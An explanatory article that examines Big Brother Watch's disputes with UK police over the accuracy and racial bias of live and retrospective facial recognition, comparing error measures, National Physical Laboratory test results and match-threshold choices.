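# Big Brother Watch's disputes over the accuracy and bias of police facial recognition

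## What police facial recognition does and what each side claims

Big Brother Watch is a London-based civil liberties group that campaigns against surveillance and relies on donations. It has followed police facial recognition since public trials of the live version began in 2016, and has disputed police claims about the software's accuracy since 2018. Its director, Silkie Carlo, was one of two claimants who lost a legal challenge to the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met, London's main force) in April 2026.

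Live facial recognition software compares faces in a street video feed with a police watchlist, the images of sought people that officers load for each deployment. No Act of Parliament deals with it specifically, so forces rely on their common law powers, within the limits of human rights, data protection and equality law. By early 2026, ten forces owned the technology, and the government was consulting on a new legal framework and had already announced a fivefold increase in camera vans. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework*, sent in February 2026, gives these details and sets out the group's current position.

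### One face in a live deployment

On 9 January 2026 the Met ran its cameras for about two and a half hours on North End in Croydon, south London, with 17,909 images on the watchlist. A shopper there walks past signs announcing the cameras and enters what police call the zone of recognition, where the camera captures faces clearly enough for the software to use. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition* describes how the software finds the face in the video frame and measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the jawline. The software uses these measurements to build a biometric template, a digital representation of the face. Templates differ between products, so a force that changes its software has to make new ones from the original photographs.

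Next the software compares the shopper's template with those on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. It raises an alert only if a score reaches the match threshold, which the Met set at 0.64 in Croydon. The same figure appears throughout the force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). If no score reaches the threshold, the system blurs the shopper's face and deletes the biometric data immediately, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

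If the software finds a possible match, it alerts the operator and officers on the street, who compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph. Police call this step adjudication. Officers are supposed to allow for poor light, a head covering, a downward glance and the known weaknesses of the software. According to a government letter published by UK Parliament, the officer first judges whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and only then what else to do.

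A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, where officers briefly questioned a man after an alert and let him go. Police later said he was on the watchlist because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. In Croydon, the system raised nine alerts from an estimated 7,720 faces. Eight were correct and one was false, and officers made six arrests.

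### Two errors and three measures

The system gives a false alert when it wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. It misses a suspect when someone on the watchlist walks through the zone without setting off an alert.

Much of the dispute between Big Brother Watch and the police is about which of three measures to quote. The false share of alerts is the number of false alerts divided by all alerts, and the group's best-known figure, 98%, is based on it. Police prefer the false positive identification rate, the proportion of passes by people *not* on the watchlist that wrongly raise an alert. The true positive identification rate is the proportion of passes by people who *are* on the watchlist that the system correctly recognises. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) gives the example of a system that picks out nine of the ten people on the list who walk past, which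 is a rate of 90%.

The first two measures can conflict. In 2026 the British Transport Police, who police the railways, tried live facial recognition at London stations. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false.

| | Croydon, 9 January 2026 | London stations, to June 2026 |
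|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 7,720 | over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 9 | 1 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| False share of alerts | 11% | 100% |
| False positive identification rate | about 1 in 7,700 | about 1 in 330,000 |

Judged by the share of alerts that were false, the station trial was a complete failure. Judged by the false positive identification rate, which police prefer, it was more than forty times better than the Croydon deployment. Both calculations are correct. The share of false alerts depends heavily on how many people the police are looking for happen to walk past, and the system correctly flagged none at the stations. The false positive identification rate shows how small an ordinary passenger's risk of a false alert was, but not whether the trial found anybody. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that by its end the trial had cost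 £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

Missed suspects are much harder to count than false matches. Officers generally find out when they stop the wrong person, but nobody notices when the system misses a wanted person, and the Met's log doesn't record it. To estimate the true positive identification rate, police have to put known people, often their own staff, on a test watchlist and send them through the crowd.

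### What the threshold does

In an invented example, a wanted man passes the camera with his head half turned and scores 0.62 against his custody photograph, while a stranger who resembles someone else on the list scores 0.61. The system flags both men if the threshold is 0.60 and neither if it is 0.64. For a given piece of software and a given crowd, raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more suspects, and lowering it does the reverse. Better software or camera positions can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold cannot.

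The false alert rate depends on the length of the watchlist as well as the threshold. The system compares each face with every image on the list, so a list ten times as long gives roughly ten times as many chances of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reported figures for this effect in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested a different product from the Met's, with its own scale of scores. At a threshold of 55, a watchlist of 1,800 images gave about one false alert in 57,000 passes by people not on the list. With 18,000 images, the figure was one in 5,700. The laboratory calculated both figures by scaling down results from a much larger list, a method that works as long as false alerts are rare. The true positive identification rate was 89% in both cases, so the system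 missed about one in nine passes by people it should have recognised.

Accuracy also depends on the location. In the same test, with the threshold unchanged, the system recognised 93% of such passes on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on one day in Oxford Street. An accuracy figure for a product therefore means little unless it comes with the threshold and watchlist size, and preferably a description of the conditions.

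### Searches after the event and on the street

Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop camera or a witness's phone, with a database of police photographs. All forces use it routinely through the Police National Database, which holds pictures taken on arrest. The operator can set the threshold and the number of top matches the search returns (National Physical Laboratory, 2025). Under the Metropolitan Police policy, the software ranks possible matches by score and a trained user decides whether to pass any of them to an investigator.

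Someone stopped after a live match can show an officer a bank card to prove who they are, but the person in a database photograph isn't present during a retrospective search. A mistake may be discovered only after an arrest. In a 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, parliamentarians asked the Home Office how it tracks arrests that relied on a facial recognition match that later proved wrong, and how many there had been.

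In the third kind, operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone with a handheld device and searches for a match on the spot. The Met is running a six-month trial, and Big Brother Watch (2026) said in November 2026 that 100 officers were involved. The group's complaint about race here is mainly about whom officers choose to scan, and that choice could produce a racial disparity even if the software made no mistakes. By the group's count, black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of these scans in South Wales but 7% of the population.

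### The case each side makes

Big Brother Watch argues that when the software makes an error, an innocent person who is stopped has to convince an officer that the match is wrong, sometimes by showing identity documents and sometimes under pressure to give fingerprints. The group says it has seen this happen to children in school uniform. It adds that if the software misidentifies black people more often, and police also send the cameras to areas where many black people live, the errors fall disproportionately on communities that already face more stops and searches.

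Its third argument concerns the law. Police say they run the software at settings where tests found no meaningful racial difference. The group replies that forces have used lower thresholds before and that there are "no safeguards to prevent them from doing so in the future". The Met's log supports the police about present practice, since the threshold was 0.64 in every deployment up to early September 2026, but it shows only what the force chose to do. Over the same months, the Met's watchlist grew from about 16,800 images to about 18,500, which by the arithmetic above raises the expected number of false alerts by about a tenth.

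The police measure false alerts as a share of all the faces scanned. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the Metropolitan Police's statement after the April 2026 judgment, the Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that more than three million faces had passed the cameras in the previous year and produced 12 false alerts, or about one in 250,000. That is far below the rate of one in 1,000 that national guidance suggests staying under in most situations. As evidence of the technology's benefits, the force cites 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls, in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

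Police acknowledge that the software can be biased at some settings. "All algorithms have some level of bias in them," Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Met and nationally, told BBC News in *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*. On this view, the task is to find a setting at which the bias does not show. Police point to the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test of the Met and South Wales software. According to the summary in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the test found settings with no statistically significant difference between demographic groups, meaning that any differences were small enough to put down to chance at the conventional 5% level.

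The Met's figures weaken Big Brother Watch's warning that, as scanning grows, even a tiny error rate could mean "hundreds, if not thousands" of people wrongly flagged. At the Met's rate, police would have to scan 25 million faces to get a hundred false alerts. Scanning five times as many faces as the Met does now would produce about 60 a year. The warning could still come true with a large enough national programme, much longer watchlists or lower thresholds, and no specific statute rules any of these out.

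Police also say that an officer checks every alert. The College of Policing distinguishes false alerts that staff reject on screen from "confirmed" ones, where they discover the mistake only after engaging with the person. The Met logged 13 false alerts between January and early September 2026, all of them as confirmed. If the force applies the national definitions, staff caught none of these mistakes by comparing the two pictures, and discovered them only by talking to the person in the street. Those conversations did work in the sense that matters most to police: BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that none of the false alerts in the Met's 2025 annual report had led to an arrest. But Big Brother Watch objects to the same conversations that exposed the mistakes.

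### The objection that accuracy cannot answer

Big Brother Watch's submission discusses privacy first and accuracy and bias last, on the final two of its 21 pages. The group argues that people in Britain do not have to identify themselves to the police unless an officer suspects them of something, and that live facial recognition reverses this by checking everyone who walks past. Even a system that never raised a false alert would do this. When the Met published its 2025 report, which gave a very low error rate, Big Brother Watch (2025) was alarmed first by the three million scans.

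Police reply that the cameras are overt and marked with signs, and that the system looks only for people on the watchlist and immediately discards everyone else's data. Big Brother Watch considers the scan itself an intrusion, however briefly the data is kept, so tests of the software cannot settle the disagreement. The group also fears the effect of permanent cameras on protests, where people have traditionally relied on some anonymity.

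The group therefore asks Parliament to ban live facial recognition. Failing that, it wants the European Union's AI Act as the minimum standard. Under that law, police may use live systems to search for suspects only when strictly necessary, for listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority except in urgent cases. The group would allow retrospective searches for serious offences such as sexual and violent crime, terrorism and burglary, provided police search only databases of known offenders and try less intrusive methods first. Better accuracy would address more of its objections to retrospective searches than to live ones.

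## Counting false matches: the 98% figure and the police reply

### Where the 98% came from

Big Brother Watch sent police forces more than 50 freedom of information requests for its 2018 report, *Face Off: The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing*. The Met's replies showed 102 false alerts and two correct ones, so 98% of its alerts were false. South Wales Police, which led the national trials, reported 2,685 alerts between May 2017 and March 2018, of which 2,451 (91%) were false.

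The arithmetic is right, but almost all the Met's alerts came from one weekend. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) lists 96 at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2017, seven at Remembrance Sunday that November and one at the 2016 Carnival. Neither correct match was a wanted criminal. One was a Carnival-goer who was no longer wanted but was still on the police's outdated list. The other was on a list of people, typically with serious mental health problems, who often contact public figures. *Flaws in recognition technology could 'change face of policing'* (Hudson, 2018) reports that most of the false alerts in South Wales came at the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017. The 98% figure therefore comes from a handful of days, and the Met moved to a reportedly more accurate version of the software after the 2017 Carnival.

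Some of the group's other statistics were less rigorous. Its headline average of 95% gives the two forces equal weight, although South Wales had about 26 times as many alerts. Adding the alerts together gives 92%. The group also wrote that 0.005% of South Wales matches led to arrests, but 15 arrests from 2,685 alerts is 0.56%, so it understated the arrest rate by a factor of about 100. In December 2018, Big Brother Watch (2018) announced that the Met's matches since May had been "100% inaccurate". There had been six matches in that period, according to the group's own later table of deployments.

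### Whether an officer's check cancels the error

The Met told Hudson that it saw no issue with false positives because "additional checks and balances" followed each alert. On this view, an alert counts as a mistake only if police act on it.

The group's own figures partly support the police reply. Police told it that on one day of the 2017 Carnival the system raised about 35 false alerts and officers stopped around five people. South Wales officers stopped 31 people after 2,451 false alerts, a little over 1%. It is therefore a serious mistake to read the 98% as the proportion of people wrongly stopped. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about the software, which had picked the wrong face whether or not an officer noticed. Police also kept pictures of people they never approached, for 30 days in London and for a year in South Wales, where the force said it stored them only for an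 academic evaluation.

The reply also depends on officers checking the alerts accurately. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex academics, watched six Met trials between June 2018 and February 2019 and sat with the officers who judged the alerts. They analysed 42 of the 46 alerts. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases, but lost four people in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been wrongly matched. The researchers called human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable".

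The Met replied that a human always made the final decision to stop someone, as Davies (2019) reported for ABC News in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*. That was true, but in those trials the human was wrong more often than right.

### 81% and one in 1,000

Fussey and Murray claimed only that eight of the 42 alerts were *verifiably* correct, but news reports said their study had found the system wrong 81% of the time. Identity checks proved 14 of the other 34 alerts wrong, but nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers rejected on screen or the four who disappeared. The false share of alerts was therefore between 33% and 81%, and probably towards the top of that range, since the researchers thought it reasonable to assume that most of the unchecked alerts were false. Big Brother Watch's table lists 38 false alerts and eight correct ones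 for the same six trials, apparently counting every unverified alert as false.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the Met put the error rate of the same trials at 0.1%. The technology site Verdict explained that the Met's figure was lower because it divided false alerts by the number of faces scanned rather than the number of alerts. If a system scans 34,000 faces and raises 42 alerts, 34 of them false, its error rate is 0.1% by the Met's method and 81% by the other.

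In Big Brother Watch's *Damning independent report on Metropolitan Police facial recognition* (2019), Silkie Carlo, the group's director, accused police of "attempting to spin stats". The researchers declined to say which method was right.

Big Brother Watch later argued that a force could scan 100,000 people, raise 17 false alerts and no correct ones, and still report an error rate of 0.017%. The Met was quoting that rate, about one in 6,000, in 2023 from a National Physical Laboratory test. The objection is sound because the Met's measure leaves out correct alerts, so an officer cannot use it to judge how far to trust an alert.

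### Old trials in a new total

In May 2023 Big Brother Watch published a report called *Biometric Britain*. In its announcement, *New report says Government should "urgently stop live facial recognition* (2023), the group said that 89% of matches had been wrong since the Met and South Wales Police introduced the technology, but acknowledged that accuracy was improving. At the time, 150 of the Met's 175 alerts and 2,825 of South Wales Police's 3,140 had been false, or just under 90% overall.

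South Wales supplied 95% of those alerts. More than four-fifths of the false ones were the same 2,451 that the group had publicised in *Face Off*, so the 2023 figure largely repeated the 2018 one. For the Met, the group's table shows three false alerts out of 19 in 2022 and 2023, or 16%. Biometric Update's *Campaign groups demand new London police boss end facial recognition use* had reported the same gap between long-run and recent rates the previous autumn. Campaigners quoted a false-alert rate of 87% for all the Met's alerts since 2016, while the force's figures for its eight trials since February 2020 gave 36%.

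Pooling doesn't explain everything. Subtracting the 2018 totals from the 2023 totals leaves 374 false alerts out of 455, or 82%, for South Wales over the five years in between. If the force counted the same way throughout, most of its alerts were still wrong for some time after *Face Off*, though the totals don't show when that changed. Readers would have learned far more from yearly figures than from a running total, and the group already had yearly figures for the Met on its website.

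### Live figures since 2024

In April 2026 the High Court ruled against Carlo in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The judgment (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) gives recent field figures from a note that one of the Met's barristers drafted at the judges' request. In 2024, up to 10 September, the Met's cameras raised one false alert per 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In the rest of that year the system raised 453 alerts, none of them false. From 1 January to 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and officers did not approach the person in four of those cases.

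The clean run in late 2024 is less remarkable than it looks. Even if 0.7% of alerts were false in the long run, a run of 453 alerts without a mistake would happen about one time in 20. The Met's 2026 log suggests a rate close to that. Its entries from 6 January to 16 October total 2,878 alerts, 17 of them false, from about 4.6 million faces.

| Force and period | Alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts | False positive identification rate |
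|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2016–2017 | 104 | 102 | 98% | not published |
| South Wales, May 2017 to March 2018 | 2,685 | 2,451 | 91% | not published |
| Met, six trials, 2018–2019 | 42 | 14 to 34 | 33% to 81% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Met, 1 January to 10 September 2024 | not given | not given | 2.1% | about 1 in 33,000 |
| Met, 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 453 | 0 | 0% | no false alerts |
| Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | 2,878 | 17 | 0.6% | about 1 in 270,000 |

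Carnival offers the closest comparison with the 98% figure. In 2017 the Met used a watchlist of 528 people at the event, and 95 of the 96 alerts were false. Over the Carnival weekend of 30 and 31 August 2026, it used cameras at four sites and a watchlist of about 18,700 images. One of the 221 alerts was false, and officers made 129 arrests. If the system had stayed the same, a watchlist 35 times as long should have produced many more false alerts.

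Big Brother Watch doubts that such records are reliable. At deployments in London, its observers saw people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped, and the Met sometimes recorded those matches as correct anyway. The 2026 log includes 49 alerts that the force counts as true but unconfirmed, and about a dozen more that are unclassified. Even if all of these were false, the share of false alerts would still be under 3%.

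The log's "False Alert Rate" column can also mislead readers, because it divides false alerts by the number of faces scanned. The row for Croydon on 9 January shows 0.01%, although one in nine alerts that day was false. In the row for Uxbridge on 1 October, the Met wrote 0.00008% instead of 0.008%, confusing fractions with percentages as Big Brother Watch had in 2018.

There is little recent data for South Wales, so *Face Off* and the 2023 totals are still the best guide to its false alerts. *How does live facial recognition work* (2026), a news explainer, reports more than 230,000 faces scanned, 10 matches and five arrests in the first three months of 2026. Those figures don't include a count of false alerts, so they can't be used to calculate either error rate.

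### When wanted people are rare

How much the rarity of wanted people matters follows from the formula for the false share:

false share = false alerts per face ÷ (false alerts per face + correct alerts per face)

In 2024, the Met's system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned, and about 47 correct alerts for every false one. At those rates, scanning 3.3 million faces would give roughly 100 false alerts and 4,700 correct ones. If wanted people were 100 times rarer in the crowd and the software made errors at the same rate per face, there would still be roughly 100 false alerts but only 47 correct ones, so about 68% of alerts would be false. The risk of a false alert for an innocent passer-by would be the same in both cases.

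Something like this happened in London in 2026. In Croydon, where the Met fixed cameras to street furniture for six months, the system scanned 470,000 faces and raised one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Met counted more than 170 arrests, according to its own *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police station trial scanned slightly more faces and also raised one false alert, but no correct ones. Passers-by faced almost the same risk of a false alert in both places, but the share of alerts that were false was below 1% in Croydon and 100% at the stations. Perhaps few wanted people passed through the stations, or perhaps the system failed to recognise them. Neither error measure shows which.

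The Met's false share fell mainly because its system raised far fewer false alerts per face scanned. South West Londoner reported a drop in the share from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure matches one day at Oxford Circus that February, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one. Between that day and 2026, false alerts per face fell about 220-fold, while correct alerts per face rose about fivefold. Putting cameras where wanted people are less rare would also lower the false share. One day with a single correct alert is a poor baseline, but the difference between the two changes is too large for rarity to be the main explanation. The Met raised its match threshold in July 2024, so some of the fall in false alerts may have come with more missed suspects, which neither measure counts.

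The police measure can also be very lenient. The limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces is a national requirement, according to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026). If a system were at that limit and found wanted people as often as the Met's did in 2026, it would raise about three false alerts for every two correct ones. Forces now do much better than this, but the requirement alone would allow a system whose alerts were mostly wrong.

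### What the group quotes now

Big Brother Watch no longer leads with the 98% figure. When the Met published its 2025 report and BBC News reported 10 false alerts in a year, the group complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, which is an argument about watchlists. Its February 2026 submission to the Home Office referred in general terms to "serious accuracy and legal issues".

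The group still uses the same measure when the result suits it. In August 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) described the station trial as having a "100% fail rate", which is correct as a share of alerts but is based on only one alert. In April 2026, the group's statistics page still showed its totals from May 2023, in which six out of seven Met matches were false. The page gives the date of the figures, but a reader could easily take them as current. Adding only the Met's alerts from the first nine and a half months of 2026 would lower the false share from 86% to about 5%.

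## The 2023 National Physical Laboratory test, match thresholds and bias

A count of false alerts doesn't show whether the errors fall evenly on different groups of people. On this, the Met and South Wales Police cite a National Physical Laboratory test of their software, version 4 of NEC's NeoFace. Mansfield (2023) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. According to Science & Technology in Policing, the two forces already knew from American tests that the software performed well, and wanted to learn how it behaved in operational use.

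### How the test worked

The laboratory recruited 405 people, most through agencies for film extras and the rest from the Met's police cadets. In July and August 2022 they walked past police cameras during five real deployments, three in Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Crowds reached 38,000 on the busiest day. Staff scanned a barcode on each participant's badge after every walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed the cameras and when.

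None of the participants was on the police watchlist. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it against its own list of about 178,000 Met custody photographs. The list had equal numbers of men and women, and of Asian, black and white people. It was about 20 times as long as any list police had used, because a normal one would have produced too few errors to study. To measure how often the software recognised people, the laboratory added the participants' photographs to the list. To measure false alerts, it left them out, so that any match with a participant had to be wrong. Each measurement covered about 4,000 passes.

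| Match threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate, 178,000 images | Estimated rate, 10,000 images | Black people falsely matched | Asian people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 1 in 25,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 1 in 25,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 1 in 7,100 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
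| 0.60, adjusted face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 1 in 6,000 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 1 in 3,700 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 1 in 1,500 | 22 | 8 | 3 |

The laboratory tested the 0.60 threshold twice. In the second test, it set the software to accept faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera, which raised both rates. The last three columns count people rather than alerts, and one person could set off several alerts.

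The rate of 1 in 6,000 that the Met quoted in 2023 comes from the adjusted run. Twelve false alerts in 4,000 passes is 0.30%. The test list was 17.8 times as long as a watchlist of 10,000 images, so the shorter list should reduce the rate proportionally, to about 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. An earlier version of NeoFace recognised only 72% of the people it should have, and raised a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 passes on much shorter lists. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) welcomed this improvement but called for more oversight.

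### Big Brother Watch's reply

Big Brother Watch (2023) responded on 5 April. Madeleine Stone, its legal and policy officer, said the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases", but acknowledged its finding that police could use settings to mitigate them.

She was right about race at the lower thresholds. Black participants made 29% of the passes, but they were 22 of the 33 people falsely matched at 0.56 and 11 of the 15 at 0.58. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at these two of the five thresholds tested, and none at 0.60 or above. Later in 2023 Big Brother Watch wrongly said the study had found significant racial bias "at most settings tested".

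The study gives little support to the claim about sex. At a threshold of 0.56 the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men, and at 0.58 seven women and eight men. It recognised women on 87% of passes and men on 90%, which was not a significant difference. The closest result to a sex effect was for black women, whom it recognised on 83% of passes, against 90% for everyone else. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 5.1% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the 5% cut-off for significance. Such a gap would make police more likely to miss a wanted black woman, but it wouldn't put innocent women at greater risk of being stopped.

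Stone also said that an error rate of 1 in 6,000 was "nothing to boast about" in cities where cameras scan tens of thousands of people a day. Her complaint is reasonable, since that rate would have produced about six false alerts on the busiest day of the test. She added that a national rollout could mean "tens of thousands of us" wrongly flagged. At 1 in 6,000, even 20,000 false alerts would require 120 million scans. A national camera network could reach that total, which is fewer than two scans a year for each person in the country. At the error rate in the Met's 2026 log, though, 20,000 false alerts would require more than five billion scans.

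The rest of her reply was about policing rather than software. She cited findings of institutional racism in the police, their refusal to publish the ethnic make-up of watchlists, and cases the group had witnessed of officers stopping black children after a wrong match. The study could not test these concerns because no officers judged the matches and the laboratory built the watchlist itself.

### What seven people can prove

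Police take the same study as evidence that the software has no significant bias at 0.60 or above. In August 2025 Pete Fussey, who had co-written the 2019 study of the Met's trials, told The Guardian that the force was drawing "decisive conclusions" from "just seven false matches". Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reported his criticism. There were in fact twelve false alerts involving seven people, but his point stands, because a test with so few people falsely matched can detect only a very large imbalance. A result that is not statistically significant therefore means the laboratory couldn't tell whether the groups faced different risks, which is much weaker than showing that the risks were equal.

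None of the seven people was white, although white participants made 45% of the passes. If errors fell evenly, the chance of this would be about 1.5% (0.55 multiplied by itself seven times). All seven were aged between 21 and 30, an age group that made about a quarter of the passes, and the chance of that, calculated the same way, is below 1 in 10,000. These are rough calculations made after seeing the results, not the laboratory's own tests, and patterns found that way tend to look more impressive than they are. Still, they make it hard to treat the 0.60 result as proof of equal treatment.

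Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a 10,000-image watchlist with the same ethnic make-up as the Met's arrests. At a match threshold of 0.60, the estimates were about 1 in 4,300 for black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for black women. They were below 1 in 10,000 for white people and Asian women. The figures come from still photographs of the same participants, so they aren't independent confirmation.

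The study also treated a system as fair if the differences were too small to matter in practice, which gives the police a better argument than statistical significance. When false alerts are very rare, even highly unequal error rates affect few people. In *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case*, Oswald, Jorgensen and two colleagues reject the idea that this settles the matter. They argue that differences in error rates can be unfair in practice even when they are not statistically significant. They also ask why nobody challenged the laboratory's method in the case that Silkie Carlo and Shaun Thompson lost in April 2026. Big Brother Watch supported that case, but the judges said that Thompson's lawyers had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, so the court never tested the study.

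At 0.64, the Met's current setting, the software made no false matches, but this doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate were 3 in 4,000, a test of 4,000 passes would still produce no false matches about one time in 20. Scaled to a 10,000-image watchlist, that rate would be about one false alert in 24,000 passes. The uncertainty is greater because each participant walked past about ten times, and repeat passes by one person provide less information than passes by different people. The Met has since recorded false alerts at 0.64, though at a rate far below one in 24,000.

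Fussey complained that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64. The laboratory did test that threshold but found no false matches, so it could not compare error rates between groups. Evidence about who is wrongly flagged at that setting has to come from live use. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in the Met's annual figures were black.

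The Met's statement in Biometric Update's article didn't address the sample size. The force called the technology "reliable and effective" and cited its 2024 rate of one false alert per 33,000 faces, which it wrongly described as "potential matches". A low overall rate doesn't show that errors fall evenly across demographic groups.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60, which is the software's default. The Met raised its threshold in July 2024 and used 0.64 throughout its 2026 deployments. The higher threshold gives the force a margin above the level at which the study found bias, but also makes the software miss more suspects. With the same face-detection settings, the software recognised people on 85% of passes at 0.60 and 79% at 0.64.

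The real figures are probably worse, because the laboratory photographed participants within a day or two of their walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The laboratory also told participants not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

Oswald and colleagues ask who will check that thresholds remain appropriate once the software is in use. The government has since promised an independent watchdog for police facial recognition in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Any watchdog will need separate evidence for each product. National policing bodies commissioned the laboratory's Corsight test to assess fairness and accuracy, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*.

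At least one force, Essex Police, has paused live deployments over the issue. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, confirmed in March 2026 that the force did so after identifying "potential accuracy and bias risks". The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says the pause came before the regulator's audit. These were potential risks, so the pause doesn't establish that the system was biased.

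### The threshold that police reversed

The 2023 study also rated the Met's retrospective searches as fair, because the software put the correct person first in every search. But everyone searched for had a photograph in the database. When the person isn't in the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, which puts the people in those photographs at risk.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured that risk for the Police National Database's software, made by Cognitec. It used photographs of 401 participants from the 2022 test and a database of about 180,000 images. The table gives the proportion of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one wrong candidate.

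| Cognitec threshold | Correct person found, when in the database | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% for white women. That ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate is so close to zero, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the rate for black women was only about five times as high, but the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57.

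At the strictest setting, 0.90, the software made no false matches, but how often it found people who were in the database still varied by race. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of black people.

The results also depend on the mix of people police search for. The laboratory recalculated them as if searches followed the pattern of police arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, although they accounted for about 1% of the arrests.

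Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The documents show that the council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the proportion of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. One document described the search as a "once effective tactic" that now gave "results of limited benefit".

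That fall doesn't show how many real suspects police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Either many of the missing matches were false, or stills from security cameras score much lower than the clear photographs in the test. The police database is also about 100 times as large as the laboratory's, so false candidates should be much more common in real searches.

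In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the council's lead for the database defended the reversal, saying that police had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council reissued its training and guidance, and said it was confident that existing checks by trained users and investigators protected people from the bias. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

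The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a correct-match rate of "over 99%" at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap is large and statistically significant. The *Summary* also says that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which would include the police's normal setting if police were searching at 0.80 or below.

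This is the best evidence for Big Brother Watch's argument that the public shouldn't rely on police to choose fair settings. Police adopted a setting that reduced the bias, then dropped it within weeks because it produced fewer leads. But the case concerns retrospective searches, not the Met's live cameras.

### Regulators and inspectors

The government was slow to tell anyone outside policing. According to the official timeline in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and received the final report in April 2025. The Home Office published it that December. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime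 Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

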